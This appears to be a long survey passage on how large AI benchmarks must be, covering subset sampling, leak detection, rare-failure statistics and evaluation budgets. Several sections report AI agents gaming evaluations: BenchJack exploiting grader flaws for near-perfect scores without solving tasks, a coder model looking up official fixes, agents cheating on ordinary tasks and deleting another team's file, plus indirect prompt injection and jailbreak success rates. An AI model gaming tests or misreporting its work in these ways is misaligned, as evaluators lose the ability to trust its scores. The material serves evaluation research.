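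Later work hasn't made such judges dependable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) distinguishes between attackers who have only indirect clues, such as scores, and those who know the judge's instructions and can search for the answer that will score highest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an attack on a model has produced a harmful answer, comparing their verdicts with human ones. On the unusual text that such attacks produce, the judges did no better than a coin flip on average. That paper studied errors rather than cheating, but a judge that makes many errors gives a cheater more to exploit.

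Agent benchmarks have a further weakness, because the agent can run programs and change files, sometimes on the same system that marks its work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a coding agent that inspects a benchmark's software for flaws and then writes an exploit. The exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way and could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

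BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The smallest, FrontierSWE, has 17 tasks, and the largest, NetArena, has 5,030. In some benchmarks, the grader accepted results that the agent could alter. In others, the agent could find the reference answers or get the grader to run the agent's code.

The audit found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw that affects every task can produce a perfect score however many tasks the benchmark has. A flaw in a single task matters more on a smaller test, since it can add 5.9 points on FrontierSWE but only 0.02 on NetArena.

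The number of kinds of task also matters. AgentBench, which combines several kinds, was the only benchmark where BenchJack's exploit worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks. If a suite has eight equally weighted kinds of task, each with its own grader, a flaw in one grader can add at most 12.5 points to a score out of 100, but it can add up to 50 if a tester keeps only two kinds, including the one with the flawed grader.

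Patching these benchmarks was harder than finding the flaws. One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of patching brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two, though BenchJack may have missed some exploits. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in the same place needed a redesign, because an agent could usually get around a patch.

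These exploits show that cheating is possible but don't measure how often models do it. Wang and colleagues also cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had found roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in each project's history.

Evaluators can look for cheating in their own records of the runs. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carries out the action and its commands show the purpose. Language models read every run, and people check each finding. This is easier with a small test, since reviewing 66 runs takes much less work than reviewing 5,000.

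Benchmark makers can also attack their own tests before release, as shash42's blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?* recommends. They look for the easiest way to raise the score and remove it if it doesn't require the intended skill. In MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, it was possible to answer at least half of the questions without seeing the images. Making a test smaller or larger by random sampling leaves such a shortcut in place.

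### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly measured how subset size affects deliberate cheating. BenchJack's ten benchmarks differed in much more than size, and Gordienko and colleagues calculated the effect of training on test items without training any models. A fixed number of known answers makes up a larger share of a smaller test, but nobody has measured how much more work it takes to cheat on 10,000 items than on 100.

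An experiment could start with 10,000 unpublished items and set 2,000 aside. Researchers would draw subsets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 items from the other 8,000, repeating each draw several times, and use all 8,000 as the largest test. They would then train a separate copy of one model to raise its score on each test. The amount of cheating would be each copy's gain on its test minus its gain on the 2,000 reserved items. Testing each copy on the same items before and after training would remove most of the variation caused by which items were drawn.

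Some copies would learn 50 random answers from their test, others the answers to the 50 most heavily weighted questions, and others every answer. A control group would train on similar questions from elsewhere. For a model that starts at 75%, learning 50 random answers perfectly should add 25 points on a 50-item test and 0.16 points on an 8,000-item test. A planted grader flaw should add about the same amount at every test size.

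The most useful result would be a measurement of how much computing it takes to produce a false 5-point gain on tests of different sizes. If the amount rose in proportion to the number of items, large tests would protect as well as expected from the arithmetic. If it rose much more slowly, perhaps because models learn an answer format or a question writer's habit that helps on many items, a large public test would be little safer than a small one.

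### Keeping items secret

Secrecy stops developers from training directly on the test items. Some benchmarks publish one part and keep another private, so that a model that has learned the published items will score suspiciously higher on them than on the private ones. *GIM* (2026) has 615 public and 205 private items. Before release, its ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 private ones. Both results provide a baseline for judging later models, though neither proves that the items are free of leaks.

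Leaks are harder to detect on a small test, as well as easier to exploit. For a model that scores near 75%, the difference between its scores on 615 public and 205 private items has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a leak has to inflate the public score by about 7 points to be detected. With 100 items in each part, the leak has to inflate it by about 12 points. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting only the private score, but a score based on 205 items has twice the standard error of one based on all 820.

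Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that private tests lose their usefulness about as often as public ones. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. For each of 60 benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap:

> saturation index = exp(−(gap/standard error)²)

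The index is close to 1 when the top five are nearly tied. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, with no meaningful difference between public and private tests. Akhtar and colleagues therefore advise against relying on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if private benchmarks saturated at half the overall rate of 48%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated.

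Even a much larger study of saturation couldn't show whether secrecy prevents cheating, because a secret test will saturate if several models master the skill without cheating, and a public test can look less saturated if cheating puts one model far ahead of the others. To measure how secrecy affects cheating, researchers would have to track the gap between scores on public and private items from the same benchmark as new models appear.

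The study also found that larger tests saturate less, but this is partly a result of how its saturation index is calculated. The standard error formula uses the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%, the index is 0.93 for a 100-item test and 0.47 for a 10,000-item test. Larger tests separate close models better, but that doesn't show whether the scores are honest.

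A secret test also becomes less secret each time someone uses it. If an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator may have no way to check.

### The adaptive GRE

Admissions testing ran into this problem in the 1990s. In November 1993, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require. It was about half as long as the paper test. Because different people would see different questions, ETS planned to offer it almost continuously.

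According to Judge Motz's 1997 opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, 22 employees of Kaplan, a test preparation company, took the adaptive GRE in the second half of 1994. ETS had used one pool of questions from the test's launch until the start of October, when it switched to a second. Three employees who took the test soon after the switch reported many of the same questions. Kaplan sent 15 more and compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use.

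Kaplan said its staff had collected 70 to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If so, the pool had fewer than 300 questions. However, Motz noted that some of Kaplan's other statements to the press appeared to be untrue. ETS's president said at the time that there was no evidence of compromised results.

In May 1994, ETS told a New York State Senate committee that it used many question pools at the same time, but it was using only one. ETS staff had warned of organized memorizing a year before the launch, according to *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests. ETS's president later testified that one or two good memorizers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

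ETS suspended the test for the last week of December, offered it on fewer dates in 1995, began to rotate its question pools and sped up work on new ones. It promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. They settled in January 1998, and Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and stop memorizing and reproducing ETS questions, as Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*.

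Adaptive admissions tests remained at risk after the changes. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* describes a later lawsuit over Scoretop.com and the reuse of questions from the business school admissions test. AI developers can collect questions more easily than Kaplan did, because their computers can record every question exactly and a single company may test dozens of versions of its model.

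### Fresh draws from a large pool

If a tester draws new random items for each test, a cheater can't know in advance which ones will appear. The expected gain from known answers is then

> expected gain = share of the pool that the cheater knows × (1 − the model's true accuracy)

The length of the test doesn't appear in this formula. Knowing ten answers in a pool of 14,000 raises a score very little on average, whether the tester draws 100 items or uses them all. A small test is easy to cheat on when its items are fixed and known, but its size doesn't make it vulnerable if the tester draws it fresh from a large secret pool.

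Short tests also reveal the pool more slowly, because a 100-item test exposes only 100 items instead of the whole pool that a full run would expose. The table shows how much of the pool a developer would know after recording the questions from several random 100-item tests.

| Recorded tests | Pool of 1,000 items | Pool of 14,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 51% |

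For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, ten recorded tests could raise the score by about 16 points with the smaller pool and 1.7 with the larger one. After 100 recorded tests, the gain could reach nearly 13 points even with the larger pool, so the tester still has to replace items.

Drawing a separate set of items for each model makes comparisons between models noisier, so rotation is a useful compromise. The tester gives every model in a testing round the same items, then retires them. At 100 items a round, a pool of 1,000 lasts ten rounds.

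Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. A model that scores near 75% will typically get scores about 6 points apart on two random 100-item tests from a large pool. Running a few older models on each new set would show whether it is unusually easy or hard. The tester should run the older models only when the round opens, because the developers of those models may also record the questions.

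Agent benchmarks rarely have enough tasks to draw a fresh subset for each round. Two random halves of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would share about 16 or 17 tasks, and two rounds with no overlap would use up the whole test. Fresh draws also don't protect against a grader flaw that affects every task.

### Limits on exposure in adaptive tests

An adaptive test can use only a small part of a large item pool. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) explains that the usual method, which always picks the most informative item, selects the same items repeatedly. People can then memorize and share them.

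One remedy is to choose items partly at random. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) pick each item at random from the five most informative ones. On five benchmarks, item exposure (the share of tests in which an item appears) stayed below 12%. Two models' tests shared 11% to 23% of their items on average, depending on the benchmark.

That is far more overlap than random draws from a large pool would produce. On HellaSwag, the most precise version of Li and colleagues' test used an average of 41 items from a pool of 5,600, and two random draws of that size would share less than 1% of their items. Choosing from a longer list of candidates would spread the selection over more items, but each answer would give less information about the model's ability.

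An item's average exposure can also be low even when most of the strongest models, which matter most, receive it. Suppose 1,000 models take an adaptive test, and one hard item goes to 80 of the 100 strongest models and to none of the others. Its overall exposure is only 8%, but a developer of strong models can expect to see it in most tests. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) therefore tracks the highest exposure within any ability group as well as the highest overall. It also tracks the share of items that the test rarely uses, since a large pool offers little protection if most of it goes unused.

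A test can keep its questions secret and still select them adaptively. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with a private pool of 2,815 medical questions from a Chinese national examination center, which had already measured their difficulty on human test-takers. A new test can therefore start without results from earlier AI models and without first showing its questions to their developers.

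## How small can a test for rare or dangerous failures be?

A model that scores 99% fails ten times as often as one that scores 99.9%. Over a million requests, that is 10,000 failures instead of 1,000. But the two scores are less than a point apart, so a subset that can't separate them may still count as accurate.

A test for rare failures should be judged by its error relative to the failure rate. If a model fails a fraction *p* of *n* independent trials, the standard error divided by *p* is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. Measuring a rate to within about 10% of its value therefore takes around 100 failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that this requires ten million trials for a model with "five-nines" reliability, which fails once in 100,000 trials.

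### What a clean result rules out

A small test will often contain no failures at all, and the tester then wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. A model that fails a fraction *p* of the time passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still possible is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

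If a test of *n* independent trials finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Chance that a model failing 1 time in 1,000 passes them all |
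|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost 0% |

If a model passes all 100 items of a safety test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 items, that limit would be 0.03%. A regression on past models' results can't make up for the missing items if those models didn't have the failure. Many full benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare failures. A model that solved all 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 could still fail on more than 4% of similar tasks.

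The rule assumes that the trials are independent, random draws from the situations in which people will use the model.

### Repeats and near-copies

If 1,000 trials consist of ten requests sent 100 times each, and the outcome depends only on the request, the tester really has ten trials. A clean result then leaves a failure rate of up to 26% possible. Usually the copies are only partly redundant. For groups of *m* similar items whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, a rough guide is

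> effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeats and variants matter. Its benchmark has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. One question, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

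The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Under a stricter rule, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times. The five models averaged 85.8% under this rule, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter rule also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the stricter rule.

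If all 16 answers in a family had been independent, 97% accuracy would have produced a pass rate of only 61%. The real rate is higher because failures recur on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 97.5% chance of getting a question right four times out of four. Asking each question once would reveal nearly all of its failures, so a tester would learn more from new questions than from repeats. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same figures were 68.7% and 52.6%, so repeats were much more informative.

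The variants were less redundant than they looked. Among the top 12 models, results within a family correlated at only 0.09 to 0.20, so by the formula above the 544 questions are worth about 340 to 430 independent ones. When one of these models failed in a family, it failed on just one of the four questions 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. A tester who kept one random question per family would miss three-quarters of these isolated failures. Methods that remove similar questions are likely to cut families down in this way.

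A test for rare failures also needs questions and grading with unusually few errors, since a correct answer marked wrong looks just like a failure. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 candidate families because of ambiguous wording, faulty variants or problems with the answers or the grading. A later audit found that about 0.3% of all the models' answers had been marked wrong but were possibly correct. False alarms at that rate would hardly affect a score of 97%, but they would outnumber real failures three to one for a model that failed 0.1% of the time.

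### Questions that every model passes

DISCO keeps the questions that past models disagree on, so it drops those that every past model passes. Many other methods based on past results also drop them, because such questions don't help rank those models or predict differences in their scores.

Dropping the items that every past model solved is the wrong rule for detecting new failures. Suppose past models all solved 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and a ranking subset comes only from the other 300. A new model then fails 14 of the 700 because an update damaged a basic skill. Its full score drops by 1.4 points, but the subset misses all 14 failures. If the tester adds 150 random items from the 700, the chance of missing all 14 falls to about 3%.

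Clustering can leave one item to represent all 700, with 70% of the weight, as it can for items that no past model has solved. There is a 98% chance that this item is not one of the 14 failures, in which case the estimate misses the problem. If it is one of them, the estimated score falls by 70 points.

*Humanity's First Exam* has a similar gap, although its purpose is to find failures on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues accepted a question as the first in a family only if at least one of five existing models failed it at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. This selection makes the benchmark efficient at finding known kinds of failure, but its failure rates don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The test could also miss a new failure on the kind of question all the earlier models passed.

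### What 25 scenarios can show

Tests of dangerous behavior in agents are often small because each scenario needs its own files, tools and grading. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the firm keeps the items private. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

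The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. It ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Even if a model's repeated runs of a scenario always had the same result, the standard error of the higher rate would be about 10 points.

Smaller gaps are much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its ranking relative to Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) is uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) are too close to rank.

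Two models that both cheat in 4% of runs on average can also behave very differently. One might cheat in 4% of runs in every scenario, while the other always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a tester cut the test to 12 random scenarios, there would be a 52% chance of dropping the one where the second model cheats, and its measured rate would then be zero. Otherwise, its measured rate would be about 8%. Anyone using a test this small needs the results for each scenario.

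More repeats can't replace missing scenarios. If a model didn't cheat in any of the 25 scenarios, and they were a random sample of the situations it will meet, it could still cheat in up to 11% of them. But the scenarios aren't a random sample of ordinary work, so a cheating rate of 4.1% doesn't mean that an agent cheats on one office task in 25. The UK AI Security Institute ran 475 trials per model and found a rate of 11.4% for GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, but its trials were all cybersecurity tasks.

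Deliberate misuse adds another problem, because an attacker can keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt is weak reassurance. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, because some requests may never work however often someone repeats them, or higher, because people learn from failed attempts.

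### Shrinking a safety test

Kelly and colleagues repeated their reliability analysis with only the 86 families whose first question all four human testers had solved, 37% fewer than in the full test. The overall pattern hardly changed. Across the 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points on the full test and from 7.0 to 80.6 on the smaller one. Individual scores moved more. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict pass rate fell from 80.5% to 77.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 63.0% to 59.0%.

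A larger cut would make the results much less certain. The public part of the benchmark has 28 families, chosen to match the mix of the whole. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on all 136 families has a margin of error of 6.4 points, and on 28 similar families the margin would be about 14 points. A model that passed all 28 could still fail on 10% of such families, compared with 2% if it passed all 136. Some skills also have very little coverage even in the full benchmark, such as logical deduction, which has only two families.

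Running a model at lower reasoning effort also saves money, but it changes the result. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon still solved nearly every family at least once, but its strict pass rate fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A low-effort run would therefore greatly overstate how unreliable this model is at the more expensive setting.

Dropping whole safety benchmarks is riskier still, because models can rank differently on different hazards. In Gray Swan's tests, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal reports that the order flipped on indirect prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads, and that Google's newest models were among the strongest. A company that kept only the cheating test could choose an agent that is easy to hijack.

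The same concern applies to safety benchmarks, eight of which researchers have tried to reduce using item response theory. A model's estimated ability can summarize its general level of safety, but an isolated weakness may barely change that estimate. To show that a reduced safety test is adequate, its makers would have to report which known failures it still detects, as well as how closely it matches the full benchmark's average.

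### Looking where failures are likelier

A tester can use fewer runs and still sample from every part of the test by sampling the riskier parts more heavily, then correcting the results for the uneven sampling. Kim and colleagues tried this with school math problems whose names and numbers could be varied to give about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three small models and took a majority vote over several answers to each version.

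The failures were concentrated in certain versions of the problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such patterns. The program starts by sampling all versions evenly. After each batch, it makes the values from failed problems more likely in the next one. After ten batches, it mixes in some even sampling so that no kind of problem drops out completely.

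The correction works by giving each failure a weight:

> weight = chance of drawing the item under even sampling / chance of drawing it under the new sampling

Suppose 1% of problems are risky and fail 10% of the time, while the other 99% fail 0.02% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 0.12%, so a tester who draws 10,000 problems at random would see about 12 failures. If half the draws come from the risky group instead, the tester would see about 500 failures there and one in the rest. Risky problems now appear 50 times as often as they would in a random sample, so each of their failures counts as 1/50. The other failure counts as 1.98, because its group appears about half as often as it would in a random sample. The estimate is (500/50 + 1.98)/10,000, which is again about 0.12%. Its standard error is 0.020 percentage points, compared with 0.035 for random sampling. Random sampling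 would need about three times as many runs to be as precise.

The saving is modest in this example because the rare failures outside the risky group cause most of the remaining error. Kim and colleagues also found modest savings in many cases. Their best combination of problem and model reduced the number of runs by a factor of 156 compared with even sampling, but the next best reduced it by a factor of about 17, and many by less than 5. The best result came from taking a majority vote over 16 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which removed most of the random errors but left the systematic ones. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same problem was almost nothing. The comparison also counts each 16-answer vote as one run, although the model has to generate all 16 answers.

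The extra precision revealed differences between models that an ordinary score would hide. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. Some combinations of model and problem produced no failures in a million samples, but their true failure rates could still be as high as 0.00053%. This limit is higher than the rule of three gives because Kim and colleagues used a stricter 99% interval, which replaces the 3 with 5.3.

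The method has to find some failures before it can focus its sampling where they are more likely. Ten batches of 1,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure, and without one the program keeps sampling evenly. The method also needs test problems with parts that a tester can vary systematically, which many open-ended requests don't have.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead search among the many answers a model could give. Their program shifts the sampling budget, while the model is writing, toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. It estimates this likelihood from the model's internal signals, so a tester needs access to them. In their experiments on safety tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling, without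 training a second model to guide the search.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A request that a model refuses every time in a short test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each request in a test. It then uses the highest values to forecast how likely the worst request will be to produce a harmful answer when many more people use the model.

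The forecast relies on a pattern in those highest values. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. If *Q* is one in a million at *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 at *n* = 1,000, then −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, it falls to 6.1 at *n* = 10,000 and 4.1 at *n* = 100,000, so the worst request in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in a test.

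The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly calculated the probability that a model would respond to a request with one specific harmful sentence. Using 900 requests, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 90,000 requests, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

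A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a dangerous failure, but it is more informative than only knowing that a test found no failures. By the rule of three, a model that passes 900 trials without a failure can still have a failure rate of up to 0.33%, or 300 failures in 90,000 requests. Testing fewer requests doesn't necessarily mean less work. If a tester can't calculate the probabilities directly and has to sample 100 answers per request, 900 requests require 90,000 answers. To reduce this number, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on requests that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

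The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those in real use, which isn't true when an attacker changes tactics after each refusal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that results on 30% of 7,725 requests reliably forecast failures on the other 70%, but those requests are 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If the researchers split the paraphrases at random, nearly every original in the larger part also had a paraphrase in the smaller one, and forecasting failures on entirely new requests would be harder.

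## How much coverage should be kept for a given budget and decision?

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose how many items of each kind to run. If the only goal is the most precise overall score, survey statisticians have a standard rule. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, and *Optimum Allocation* (2025), a university lecture, gives the version for items with different prices. The number of items in each group should be proportional to

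> weight × spread / √(cost per item)

The weight is the group's share of the overall score, and the spread is the standard deviation of results within the group. If items are marked right or wrong and a model solves a fraction *p* of them, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 for a model that solves half and 0.3 for one that solves 90%.

The square root comes from comparing how much a dollar reduces variance in each group. If a group already has *n* items, adding one reduces the variance of the overall score by about (weight × spread)²/*n*². Dividing by the item's cost gives the reduction per dollar. At the best split, this is equal in all groups, since otherwise the tester could lower the variance by moving a dollar from one group to another. Solving for *n* gives the rule.

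### Dividing $200

Suppose a suite has three parts with the weights and prices below, and a spread of 0.5 in each. With a $200 budget, the rule gives these numbers.

| Part | Weight | Cost per item | Items | Spending | Standard error of the part's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 80% | $0.01 | 6,690 | $67 | 0.6 points |
| Coding problems | 15% | $0.10 | 397 | $40 | 2.5 points |
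| Agent tasks | 5% | $5 | 19 | $93 | 11.6 points |

The exact number of agent tasks is 18.7. The overall score has a standard error of 0.85 points. If the tester ignored prices and kept items in proportion to the weights, $200 would buy about 730 items and the standard error would be 1.85 points. Reducing the error to 0.85 points that way would cost about $950.

The overall score is precise, but the agent score rests on only 19 tasks and is too imprecise to be much use. If a model's agent skill falls by 20 points, its overall score falls by only one point, and the tester can't reliably detect the drop even from the separate agent score. The tester can instead set a minimum number of agent tasks and use the rule to divide the rest of the budget.

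| Agent tasks | Knowledge questions | Coding problems | Error on agent tasks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,420 | 558 | 15.8 points | 0.95 points |
| 19 (the rule's choice) | 6,690 | 397 | 11.6 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 4,710 | 279 | 10.0 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 3,140 | 186 | 9.1 | 1.01 |
| 35 | 1,570 | 93 | 8.5 | 1.34 |

Requiring 25 agent tasks cuts the error on them to 10 points and raises the overall error only from 0.85 to 0.89. A modest minimum adds little overall error because that error changes slowly near its lowest value. Further away, it rises quickly. Going from 30 tasks to 35 adds a third of a point to the overall error and barely reduces the error on the agent score.

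The minimum number of tasks should depend on the smallest change the tester needs to detect. A standard error of 5 points on agent tasks requires (0.5/0.05)² = 100 tasks, which cost $500, so a $200 budget is too small however it is divided. A tester who needs that precision has to find more money or drop the claim about agent skill.

National statistics offices have the same problem with small regions. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, from a Statistics Canada journal, notes that setting minimum sample sizes for groups, as well as optimizing an overall criterion, may often be desirable. Wright's procedure handles such limits exactly by starting every group at its minimum, then adding one item at a time to the group where it reduces the variance most, up to each group's maximum. Maximums matter for agent tests because, with $1,000, the rule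 would call for 93 agent tasks and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66.

The tester also has to know the spreads in advance. *Position* (2025) proposes a pilot for the related problem of dividing repeated runs among questions. The tester runs each question a few times, estimates its spread, and divides the remaining runs in proportion to the estimates. But if a model succeeds on a question 90% of the time, a short pilot of five runs has a 59% chance of showing only successes. The estimated spread would then be zero, and the question would get no further runs. A minimum also protects against this.

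### When more items stop helping

The error figures above treat items as independent draws. Real items share topics, formats and authors, so a model that does unexpectedly well on one bird question will probably do well on the next. If the results have an average correlation of *r* after allowing for general ability, the earlier formula for near-copies applies to the test as a whole, and *n* items are worth about

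> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/*r*, however many items the tester runs.

| Items run | Worth, if *r* = 0.001 | Worth, if *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 |

With *r* = 0.001, the 6,690 knowledge questions in the example give as much information as about 870 independent ones, and the error on general knowledge is 1.7 points instead of 0.6. Running half as many would raise the error only to 1.8 points and free $33 for six more agent tasks. This ceiling applies only when the tester wants to measure the underlying skill, not just the score on those particular questions.

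Such a small correlation is hard to estimate from a small test. With results from 70 models on 200 items, the estimate has a standard error of at least 0.0008, nearly as large as the correlation. The tester would have to use a value from larger benchmarks of the same kind.

Whole benchmarks have a similar ceiling. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed about 31,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Leaving out the effects of scaffolds, their formula for *b* benchmarks with *t* tasks each is

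> reliability = *M* / (*M* + *B*/*b* + *T*/(*bt*))

where *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *B* the variance from models being suited to particular benchmarks, and *T* the variance from single tasks. Suppose *M* = 1, *B* = 1 and *T* = 10, and the tester can afford 90 tasks. If they all come from one benchmark, reliability is 1/(1 + 1 + 0.11) = 0.47, and even infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.5. With ten tasks from each of nine benchmarks, it is 0.82.

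In the real data, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. The small number of scaffolds tested also limited reliability, so even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. These results apply to ranking underlying models for general agent work. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed model and scaffold, were already reliable within single benchmarks, at 0.94 to 0.99. A company choosing a finished coding agent therefore has little reason to run web-browsing tasks.

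Perlitz and colleagues found the same advantage in spreading a budget when they studied prompts. HELM ran each test example with three prompts, each containing a different set of solved examples. For the same number of calls, running more test examples, each with one randomly chosen prompt, was more reliable.

For a fixed number of agent runs, trying more tasks once each gives a more precise score than repeating fewer tasks. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of all tasks and a 20% chance on the rest. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, while five runs on each of 20 tasks give 7.8. Repeating tasks is better only when the tester has run out of new ones or wants to know how consistent the agent is.

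### Stopping when the answer is clear

A tester can also save money by deciding during the test how many items to use. Perlitz and colleagues built an early version of this approach, Flash-HELM, in 2023. They reasoned that the order of the top models matters much more than the exact position of a weak one. Flash-HELM first tests a new model on 20 examples, then estimates its rank and the likely error in that rank. If the model would still be far down the list after allowing for the error, the test stops. Otherwise it continues with 50, 200 and 1,000 examples, and finally the full set.

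Suppose a model ranks 30th on the smallest sample and the rank could be off by six places. Its best plausible rank is 24th, which is still in the lowest tier (20th and below), so testing can stop. On seven new models, this procedure gave ranks close to those from full HELM with up to 200 times less computation. It saves the most computation on weak models, while a model competing for first place still needs the full run. Even the full run may not settle which model is best, since HELM's top two models swapped places in 22% of the alternative versions of the benchmark that Perlitz and colleagues simulated.

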